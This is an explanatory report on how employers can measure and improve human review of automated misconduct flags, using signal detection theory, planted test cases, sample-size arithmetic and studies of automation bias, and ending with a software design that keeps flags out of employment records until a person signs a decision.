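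Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily keep people from missing rare cases either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments on several ways to help people find rare targets. Making people slow down didn't work, and neither did having two people search together. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. The pairs worked together, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reviewers who judge each case independently.

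The strongest evidence for better alerts comes from *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched in random order to software that warned doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, doctors gave 12% fewer of these combinations. Fewer warnings apparently made the remaining ones more effective.

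Only five of the nine units in the trial had used such alerts before. In the other four, some of the improvement may have come from having alerts at all. The trial also tested only whether doctors heeded correct alerts, not whether they recognised wrong ones. For workplaces, it suggests that removing low-value alerts need not make people miss important cases, which is the usual objection to removing them.

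That objection still applies if an employer only raises the threshold, since some guilty workers would drop out of the queue along with the innocent ones. A better approach is to find the rule that produces the wrong flags. At UZ Leuven, one pairing of two types of blood thinner generated 44% of the "very severe" alerts, and doctors overrode 92% of those. If most of those overrides were appropriate, changing that one rule would do more to ease the doctors' workload than urging them to pay attention. Connecting Amazon's leave and attendance programs could likewise remove its mistaken no-show flags without hiding real absences.

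People can also filter flags before the final review. ProctorU claimed in Times Higher Education's *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn't work* that when its trained proctors checked sessions first, faculty had 85% fewer incidents to review and paid more attention to them. The company was selling the proctors' services, and as the California exam showed, an earlier human check may filter very little. But if the claim is right, the extra staff helped largely by giving the final reviewers fewer flags.

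An employer will still need enough reviewers for flags that better data can't resolve, particularly those about intent. A more precise queue may also make reviewers complacent, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, but the risk is worth taking. Suppose better data reduces the wrong flags from 495 to 100 and keeps all 90 right ones. The two reviewers would then have about 75 minutes for each flag. Even if they trusted the flags enough to uphold every one unread, they would punish 100 innocent workers, only one more than the skilled reviewer did with the original queue.

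## How can an employer test whether review stops wrong flags?

An employer can give its reviewers flags it already knows to be right or wrong, then count how many of each they uphold. In the invented example, the skilled reviewer was assumed to uphold 90% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones. A real employer may know only what share of all flags its reviewers upheld, which is much less useful because it doesn't separate right flags from wrong ones.

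### Why the share of flags upheld proves little

Suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the flags they receive. If 90% of the flags are correct, the reviewers may have made no mistakes. But in the invented queue, only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, and reviewers who uphold 90% of them uphold about 527. Even if those include all 90 correct flags, the other 437 are wrong.

The employer therefore needs to know the flags' precision, the share of them that are correct, to interpret the share upheld. If the share upheld is larger than the precision, reviewers wrongly upheld at least the difference. Otherwise, they may have wrongly upheld none. For example, reviewers who uphold 90 of the 585 flags may have picked out all the guilty workers or 90 innocent ones.

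The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, calls counting reviewers' rejections a simple method and a starting point for further investigation, which seems right. A count of zero is the most revealing result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. Requiring a minimum number of rejections would achieve little, though, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting flags at random.

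Overall accuracy can also mislead. In this queue, 495 of the 585 flags are wrong, so a reviewer who rejects every flag without reading it is correct 85% of the time. The skilled reviewer is correct only 82% of the time, but catches 81 guilty workers whom the other reviewer would clear.

### Separating discernment from suspicion

The employer needs to know both the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold and the share of wrong flags they uphold. Neither is enough alone, since a reviewer can uphold every correct flag by upholding everything.

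Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two. Imagine that each file leaves the reviewer with an impression of guilt, and that the impression tends to be stronger when the flag is right. The reviewer upholds the flag if the impression passes some threshold. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains, the theory separates sensitivity, the ability to distinguish signal from noise, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands. Sensitivity is written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

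d′ = z(share of right flags upheld) − z(share of wrong flags upheld)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into about 0.25 and 90% into about 1.28.

Suppose a reviewer receives 90 right flags and 495 wrong ones, and upholds 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer's d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. The reviewer therefore has some ability to do so, but 297 of the 378 upheld flags are wrong. If the reviewer upholds 90% of both, d′ is zero, because whether a flag is right makes no difference to the decision.

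The reviewer's general leaning is

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right flags upheld) + z(share of wrong flags upheld)]

The reviewer leans towards upholding flags if *c* is negative and towards rejecting them if it is positive. The table applies both formulas to the invented queue.

| Reviewer | Right flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | d′ | *c* | Guilty workers punished | Innocent workers punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
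| No discernment | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.3 | 81 | 446 |
| Some discernment, upholds readily | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | −0.8 | 81 | 297 |
| Some discernment, demands more evidence | 57% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 52 | 99 |
| Skilled | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 81 | 99 |

If a reviewer with some discernment starts to demand more evidence before upholding a flag, they spare 198 innocent workers but clear 29 more guilty ones. The skilled reviewer spares just as many innocent workers without clearing those additional guilty ones. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may change only how much evidence they demand (*c*), whereas giving them access to the leave system could improve their ability to tell wrong flags from correct ones (d′).

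A reviewer's sensitivity depends on the available evidence as well as on the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring of AI as a signal detection task and considers both whether people can reach the relevant cues in time and whether they notice them. A careful reviewer who cannot open the leave system may be almost unable to tell mistaken no-show flags from correct ones (a d′ near zero).

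In Duolingo's experiment with exam proctors, new guidelines cut the share of fake flags that proctors upheld from 50% to 29%, and the share of genuine flags from 91% to 87%. If every genuine flag was right, the same calculation gives a rise in d′ from 1.3 to 1.7 and in *c* from −0.7 to −0.3, so the proctors became better at telling fake flags from genuine ones and less inclined to accuse. The formula also assumes bell curves of equal width, so an employer should report the two rates alongside d′.

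### Placing test cases in the queue

An employer can measure how well reviewers catch wrong flags by placing test cases, which have known answers, in the queue. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers detect them. *Human review*, an audit guide from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also lists mystery shopping as an option.

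Airports have long used a similar method. Software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

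Officers who scored better on the projected images were more likely to find the real items, so the images measured a relevant skill. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the images. An employer should likewise expect reviewers to do worse on real flags than on test cases.

Part of the difference may come from test images that look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images could undermine the method. Reviewers could similarly recognize a workplace test case by an unfamiliar employee number or an unusually tidy log. Closed cases are better material. An employer could take an old no-show flag caused by a missing leave entry, change the name and dates, and put an approved leave request in the leave system but not in the reviewer's file. The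 test would then measure whether reviewers look for the request.

The airport's data did not include how often officers wrongly stopped harmless bags, so an officer who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. Similarly, if an employer plants only wrong flags, a reviewer who rejects every flag will get a perfect score, so the test needs correct flags too. The proportion of correct flags should be close to that in the real queue, because the low-prevalence effect means a different mix could make reviewers more or less inclined to reject flags.

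Test cases can harm real workers if the employer is careless. A reviewer might uphold a fake accusation, mention it to the worker's manager or remember it the next time the worker's name appears. The employer can reduce this risk by inventing a worker based on a closed case and making sure beforehand that no decision on a test case can reach the employment record. Someone running the test should answer any questions meant for the worker or manager, or the test will penalise reviewers who try to hear the worker's side.

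The employer should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has decided. At the airport, officers who spotted a projected image then had to re-examine the real bag without it. Test cases also take time from real ones. Reviewing sixty fraud test cases at 45 minutes each takes 45 hours, so workers suspended before review may have to wait longer.

Reviewers may also fear the test. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. It describes Polish job centres where a handbook told staff that the system recorded any change they made, and staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. An employer can reduce this fear by announcing the tests in advance and using early results to improve the process before judging individual reviewers.

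### How many test cases are enough?

A perfect score on a small test does not rule out a significant error rate. If reviewers uphold none of 60 false flags, their true error rate could still be close to 5%, because reviewers with that rate would get all 60 right about one time in 20. In the invented queue, a 5% rate would mean punishing about 25 innocent workers each month. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 false flags, all of which reviewers must reject.

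If reviewers uphold 12 of the 60 false flags, the best estimate of the share they uphold overall is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. At those rates, reviewers would uphold flags against 60 to 160 innocent workers a month. An employer needs a larger sample, about 300 false flags in each round of testing, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%.

The uncertainty in d′ is also large. If reviewers uphold 54 of 60 right flags and 36 of 60 wrong ones, d′ is about 1.0, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6.

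Each type of flag needs its own test, because reviewers who can check an attendance record may misjudge whether a driver intended fraud. If the invented employer tested 60 right and 60 wrong flags of each type, attendance and fraud, it would need 240 cases. At 10 minutes per attendance case and 45 per fraud case, the test would take 110 hours. The employer's two reviewers have about 35 spare hours a month between them under the original threshold, so they would need more than three months.

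Comparing individual reviewers takes even longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Officers needed an average of 125 test images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They needed 214 for 0.8, the recommended minimum when scores have consequences for individuals.

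These numbers follow the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

*k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Going from 125 images to 214 makes the test about 1.7 times as long, which raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.8.

If test cases made up 3% of the invented queue, close to the airport's rate, each reviewer would see about nine a month and would need two years to see 214. The number needed would differ in another workplace, because reliability depends on how much reviewers differ from one another. At the airport, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, as average scores rose and officers became harder to tell apart. The officers may have improved or may have learned to recognise the images, so an employer should regularly replace its easiest test cases.

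### When the facts are in dispute

Test cases work best when the employer can check the correct answer in records. It is harder to establish whether a driver deliberately provoked cancellations. Even some of Duolingo's fake flags may have been correct, since some of the test takers could have cheated undetected.

An employer can investigate a random sample of real flags much more thoroughly than the queue normally allows. It could interview the workers, obtain messages and check the raw data behind each flag. The sample has to include both rejected and upheld flags, or the employer cannot calculate either rate.

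A panel can then judge the evidence without seeing the original decision. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a useful procedure from AI research. Three reviewers examined 400 randomly selected pairs of cases without seeing one another's answers or the judgements of AI models. They then discussed their disagreements and recorded their reasons. They distinguished cases that remained ambiguous from those where the correct answer was "unknown".

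An employer could test its review process with a blind second review by a panel of three people who do not know whom the software flagged. The employer would have to mix in files from unflagged workers, because a panel that received only flagged cases could guess why they were there. Agreement among the panel does not prove that it is right, since a missing leave record could mislead all three members. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, similarly acknowledges that its "correct" answers were human judgements that may sometimes have been wrong.

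Some flags will remain unsettled, and leaving them out can make the results look more certain than they are. Suppose a panel examines 100 fraud flags and finds 20 right, 60 wrong and 20 that it cannot settle. The original reviewers had upheld 18 of the right flags, 24 of the wrong ones and 16 of the unsettled ones. If the unsettled flags are excluded, the reviewers upheld 40% of wrong flags. Depending on which of the unsettled flags were wrong, the real figure could be from 38% to 53%.

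The employer can also test whether the evidence justified each decision, which does not require knowing who was guilty. If its policy is to reject any flag the evidence does not support, upholding the 16 unsettled flags was a mistake even if some of those workers had cheated.

### Hiding the flag

Test cases measure how many mistakes reviewers make, but not how many of those mistakes the flag caused. To find that out, an employer can randomly choose which reviewers see the software's flag and compare their decisions with those of the other reviewers on similar files.

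*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation that did this with court files. Each participant reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases, with a ten-minute limit per case. Only one group saw an AI system's recommendations and citations, but both groups otherwise had the same information. The researchers had reference answers and recorded how long participants spent on each requirement.

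In the simulation, the website automatically marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out. If an employer's software similarly upholds flags at a deadline, the workplace test should record those cases separately. Otherwise, reviewers who ran out of time could appear to have trusted the software.

Hiding a workplace flag from reviewers is harder, since the flag is usually the reason for the review. The employer can mix the flagged workers' files with those of randomly chosen unflagged workers and ask reviewers to judge every file without knowing which were flagged. In the invented example, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged workers are guilty. If reviewers find misconduct in 30 of 300 unflagged files, nearly all 30 findings are probably wrong. Reviewers may do even worse on wrongly flagged workers, whose records tend to look more suspicious.

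*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI systems that write software, recommends sampling unflagged cases to estimate what a monitor misses. When misconduct is rare, the sample must be large. The invented employer would have to check about 2,400 unflagged workers for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10 guilty ones. These checks also intrude on people nobody suspects, so the employer should remove names from the files and use only records it already holds.

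### Why a single test can mislead

Reviewers may behave differently after months of seeing flags than they did in the first week. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes, as reported in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They divide the total effect of assistance into an immediate effect, from first receiving it, and a habituation effect, from receiving it repeatedly.

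Suppose reviewers uphold 20% of wrong flags when they cannot see the software's label. They uphold 30% in the first week with the label and 50% after six months. The label's immediate effect is 10 percentage points, and habituation adds another 20. An employer that tested only in the first week would estimate that the label leads to about 50 more innocent workers being punished a month, but the eventual number is about 150.

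Randomly showing the label on half of each reviewer's cases would not solve this. Reviewers would carry habits from labelled cases into later ones, but they would see fewer labels than in normal work. In Wang and Baiocchi's simple model of growing automation bias, reviewers would become only half as habituated, so the test would measure an effect of 20 percentage points instead of 30.

Wang and Baiocchi's alternative is to randomise which reviewers see the label and when. Some always see it, some never do, some start seeing it at different times, and others stop. An employer can detect habituation by comparing reviewers who have just started seeing the label with those who have seen it throughout. Comparing reviewers who have just stopped seeing it with those who never saw it shows whether using the software has changed reviewers' own judgement, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect.

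The design needs many reviewers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when habituation was weak. It also assumes that reviewers do not influence one another, which is doubtful in a shared office.

An employer with two reviewers cannot run such an experiment, but it can repeat its test cases every few months and should repeat them after a software update. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a monitor can keep the same interface while changing which cases reach people. Earlier results may then no longer apply.

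### What logs and appeals can add

Employers can use time and access logs to detect a missing review more reliably than to confirm a good one. If a reviewer upheld 200 no-show flags without opening the leave system, the employer knows the reviewer did not check those flags there. But a reviewer can open a record without reading it, and reviewers who know they are being timed may leave files open while they do something else.

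*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and checking decision records for missing information. The ICO recommends logging each override and the reason for it. In a disciplinary queue, it matters at least as much to record the reasons for upholding flags, because those are the decisions that hurt workers. If dozens of explanations only repeat the software's alert, the employer has grounds to re-examine those cases.

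An employer can use successful appeals to build test cases, but not to establish the overall error rate. It should add cases from other sources, since appeals may overrepresent mistakes that are easy to prove.

### What regulators and employers have published

The ICO has examined how employers use automated tools in recruitment. Its report, *Meaningful human involvement*, found that most employers thought their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were solely automated in practice. Employers could not consistently show how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The report gives no figures for how often managers caught or missed the software's mistakes.

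In its case study, software labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. An average across all candidates can hide this failure, and an employer that measured only the manager's work on green candidates could conclude that the review was careful. Tests therefore need to cover each score band separately.

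Duolingo's published results come closer to what an employer would need, although its proctors judged test takers rather than employees. An employer could go further by publishing, for each type of flag, how many right and wrong flags it included in the test, how many of each its reviewers upheld, and when it ran the test. Outsiders could then calculate how often reviewers upheld right flags and wrong ones, and judge how far to trust those rates given the sample.

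## Which review procedures help people reject wrong flags?

An employer that has measured how often its reviewers uphold wrong flags can try to lower that rate by changing how they work. The two changes with the best support are having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the software's conclusion, and having them uphold a flag only if something other than the flag supports it. Explaining the software's output sometimes makes people accept more of its mistakes. Most of the experiments gave artificial tasks to members of the public recruited online, so they are a better guide to which measures are promising than to how many dismissals each would prevent.

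### When a person and a machine beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For choices between fixed options, such as upholding or rejecting a flag, that shortfall was 0.27.

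The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time and people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

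Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Workplace flags usually come from rules or statistical models, so the 2024 analysis is the closer comparison, but the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

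The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those studies could explain this. A review queue already divides the work, because software screens every worker and a person examines those it flags. Suppose the skilled reviewer from the earlier example, who upholds 90% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones, judged all 10,000 workers without software and made mistakes at the same rates.

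| Who decides | Guilty workers missed | Innocent workers punished | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| Reviewer alone | 10 | 1,980 | 1,990 |
| Software, then reviewer | 19 | 99 | 118 |

A reviewer and the software do better together than either does alone because they make different mistakes. A good procedure preserves that advantage by giving the reviewer evidence that the software lacked, or by keeping the software's conclusion from influencing how the reviewer reads the file.

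### Judging the evidence before seeing the flag

People who see a verdict before judging a case tend to adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to have people judge the case before they see the verdict. They modelled the screen in their experiment on RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia and asks officials to confirm or modify the rating. Officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

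In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that supported the same verdict. A fictitious AI rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants gave their judgement before they saw the rating, and half gave it afterwards.

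When the AI was wrong, 66% of people who judged before seeing its rating were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer cases, those who had not yet seen the AI's mistake also judged more accurately.

But the advantage faded once people saw the AI's rating. Those who had judged first could then confirm or change the AI's answer, and only 43% gave a correct final verdict, not significantly more than the 34% among people who saw the rating first. Few participants in either group fully endorsed the AI's mistake, but many chose a "medium" probability of guilt. In a disciplinary case, that might lead to a warning instead of a dismissal, but a warning would still punish an innocent worker.

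An employer can protect a reviewer's first judgement by recording it and allowing changes only in response to new evidence. The flag should not count as new evidence if the reviewer has already examined the data behind it. Agudo and colleagues did not test such a rule, but their results suggest that judging before seeing the flag may achieve little without one.

Judging first also makes reviewers less accurate when the software is right. Of those who judged first, 35% were right in both of the cases where the AI was correct, compared with 63% of those who saw its rating beforehand. If the two cases were equally hard, that is about 59% and 79% per case. In the queue of 495 wrong flags and 90 right ones, if every inaccurate answer counted as a wrong decision, judging first would spare about 145 more innocent workers but clear about 18 more guilty ones. In a queue where nearly every flag was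 right, it would cause more wrong decisions than it prevented.

Reviewers will usually know that they received a file because of a flag, but the employer can hide the score and the accusation and ask them a neutral question such as "Where was this worker on 3 March?"

### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or an enforced pause, that interrupts a quick judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of an AI's competence and then stop examining its individual suggestions.

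In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the same information. The table gives the results for meals where the AI was wrong.

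| What participants saw | Followed the AI's mistake | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation after a forcing step | 48% | 27% |

The forcing steps helped, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing steps made no difference to accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three steps, so a delay may work as well as answering first, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

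Participants found the system more complex with the forcing steps, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them. Both results suggest that the steps may work less well for a tired reviewer with a daily target. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Assessing that risk is more like reviewing misconduct than choosing ingredients is, because a mistake could endanger someone or wrongly label a patient as dangerous.

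Warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes may barely help while they can see its output. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns where the AI gave wrong advice, people who had received a warning made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% without a warning and 4% without the AI. The warning may have had more effect on the habits people formed while using the AI. After the researchers removed it, people who had received the warning made errors on the same kind of pattern 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not.

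### Explaining the flag

Telling reviewers why the software raised a flag may not help them reject wrong flags, even though it should make faulty reasoning easier to spot. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations, including wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. Their own experiment cannot show whether this is true, because everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation.

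In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger improvements over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. But people could improve on average by accepting more correct outputs, so the 2026 result does not establish that explanations help them reject wrong ones.

Explanations seem more useful when they make checking easy. Across five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced reliance on wrong outputs only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A flag that reads "Attendance risk 94%, mainly because of recent absences" gives a reviewer little to check, but one that reads "No approved leave found for 3 March; leave data last updated on 27 February" shows that the leave data may be out of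 date.

Software can also warn reviewers about its possible bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people in the United States decided whether to grant parole. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers set the recommendations to be correct half the time and generated the charts at random.

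The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants worked alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the AI and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed near 60%. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and found the system harder to use when it included the chart.

The narrowing gap may well be a statistical artefact. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time regardless of ethnicity would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study ruled this out, but the gaps they found are close to these. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that a bias chart would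 make disciplinary reviewers fairer.

### Giving reasons for both decisions

Reviewers may favour whichever decision takes less work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. To reject a figure, half only had to mark it as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The extra step led people to reject fewer figures and accept more wrong ones.

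The extra task did not reduce overall accuracy, which was 68% with the task and 66% without it, because people also rejected fewer correct figures. That difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. But where most flags are wrong, a general reluctance to reject flags mostly hurts innocent workers.

Requiring reviewers to explain only their rejections creates the same imbalance, and requiring a reason for either decision should remove it. This is an inference from the experiment, in which participants entered numbers instead of reasons and nobody had to justify accepting a figure.

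A reason for upholding a flag should also include evidence beyond the flag itself. "The system recorded an unexcused absence" only repeats the flag. Duolingo's exam proctors rejected more fake flags once they had to see suspicious behaviour in the video before upholding one. They were doing their normal jobs, which makes this result more relevant than most laboratory findings. However, this requirement will let some guilty workers escape because the evidence against them is incomplete.

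### Adding an independent second reviewer

Two reviewers can catch each other's mistakes if neither knows what the other decided. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested a related idea with 428 online workers, who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw an answer from another person who had not seen the AI's. These second opinions led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also to reject more of its right ones, and accuracy did not change significantly.

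Competent second reviewers might do better. The researchers varied how often the second opinion agreed with the AI, and in one group it agreed only 30% of the time. Since the AI was right on 75% of the reviews, those second opinions could have been right at most 55% of the time. The participants also made the final decision, whereas an employer can give each reviewer a separate vote.

Suppose the employer punishes a worker only if two skilled reviewers independently uphold the flag. The first upholds 81 right flags and 99 wrong ones. Of those, the second, working at the same rates, upholds 73 right flags and 20 wrong ones. Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring both spares 79 more innocent workers but also clears 8 more guilty ones.

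The second reviewer has to examine 180 files, which would take about 63 hours if attendance and fraud flags appeared in the same proportions as before, but the employer's two reviewers have only 35 hours to spare. A second reviewer who receives only upheld flags can also infer the first reviewer's decision, so the employer should mix in some rejected ones.

### Hearing the worker before deciding

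The worker may be the only person who knows about the record that would clear them, such as an email approving their leave. In the Amsterdam appeal, the court found human intervention plausible only in the case where Uber had interviewed the driver.

Neither that ruling nor Agudo and colleagues' experiments measure how many mistakes an interview prevents. Participants in the experiments read witness statements but could not question the defendant. But if half of the 99 innocent workers whom the skilled reviewer would punish could point to a record that cleared them, interviewing everyone the reviewer was about to punish would spare about 50.

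Reviewers should question the employee before deciding, because a reviewer who has already decided may treat any reply as an excuse. The question should leave room for an innocent answer. "Where were you on 3 March?" does this better than "Explain your unexcused absence." Reviewers should not count a lack of reply as an admission, since people who are ill or on leave may not read messages from work.

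Asking the worker about a flag takes time, and a guilty worker may lie or destroy evidence. In a suspected theft, the employer may need to secure the records before asking. For most attendance flags, there is no evidence to destroy, and the reviewer can check the worker's answer against the leave system.

### Rewarding and protecting reviewers who reject

Paying people to be accurate may not help if they are already trying. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. A larger bonus that more people could win might work.

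Their results also suggest that motivated reviewers still miss errors they lack the knowledge to recognise. Participants corrected 82% of spelling mistakes, such as a confused digit, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Similarly, a reviewer could confirm that a worker was inactive for 30 minutes without realising that the law protected the break. Training reviewers in such rules may prevent more wrong decisions than offering them a bonus.

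People who were more sceptical of AI made fewer mistakes overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. An employer that chose sceptical reviewers might therefore clear more guilty workers too.

Reviewers can also uphold a flag because they fear punishment, as staff in the Polish job centres did. An employer can promise not to penalise reviewers who follow the procedure and reject a flag, even if the worker later turns out to be guilty. The Polish example is a reason to make this promise, but it does not show how much the promise would change decisions.

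### One attendance flag, reviewed twice

Suppose a worker has approved leave on 3 March, but nobody has entered it in the attendance software. The software finds a scheduled shift, no swipe at the gate and no recorded leave, so it flags an unexcused absence.

The first employer's reviewer sees the worker's name, the words "unexcused absence", a score of 94 out of 100 and a button marked "Approve". To reject the flag, she would have to write an explanation. She looks at the attendance software, which again lists no leave, and clicks the button. The worker receives a warning, and the employer can truthfully say that a person reviewed the flag.

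The second employer combines the measures with better support.

| What the reviewer does | Evidence for the measure |
|---|---|
| Judges the schedule, gate data and leave system before seeing the flag, and records an answer | Laboratory only |
| Upholds the flag only if a record other than the flag supports it | Working exam proctors, without random assignment |
| Asks the worker before upholding | Court cases, which do not measure its effect |
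| Sends a flag she would uphold to a colleague who does not know her decision | Laboratory only, with mixed results |
| Gives a one-line reason for either decision | Laboratory only, and indirect |

This reviewer receives a file with the question "Where was the worker on 3 March?" She finds the leave approval in the leave system and records that the worker was on leave. She then sees the flag, which contains no evidence she has not already checked, so she rejects it and gives the approval as her reason. She does not need to contact the worker or involve a colleague.

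If the approval had existed only in a manager's email, the leave system would not have cleared the worker. The reviewer would then have asked the worker where they were, and the worker could have forwarded the email. If the worker had not replied, the reviewer would have asked the manager before deciding.

The employer's two reviewers would have just enough time to do this for attendance flags in their 35 spare hours a month. If the first check leaves about 123 of the 400 attendance flags unresolved, a second 10-minute review of each would take about 21 hours. The remaining 14 hours would allow about seven minutes per worker to ask what happened, enough for a short message but not an interview.

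## How can software keep flags out of employment records?

An employer can build its software so that a flag cannot change a worker's pay, access, shifts or job until a named person has signed a decision. This protects workers even when reviewers are overloaded, absent or careless, which a review procedure alone does not. The design uses security principles that engineers developed to protect computer systems from intruders and dishonest insiders. Workplace discipline is a new use for these principles, and the case for it is based on how they work rather than on trials with flagged workers.

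### A separate store for flags

In this design, the flagging software saves its output in a separate database, the flag store. The software can read the schedules, swipe times and leave records it needs, but it has no permission to write to the personnel, payroll, access or scheduling systems. Only another program, the decision service, has permission to make disciplinary changes in those systems, and it makes one only when it receives a decision signed by an authorised person.

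The decision includes the worker's name, the event, evidence other than the flag, the reasons and the exact change, such as a written warning. The signature should be digital, meaning a code computed from the text with the signer's secret key. If someone later altered the warning to a dismissal, the code would no longer match the text and the decision service would refuse the change.

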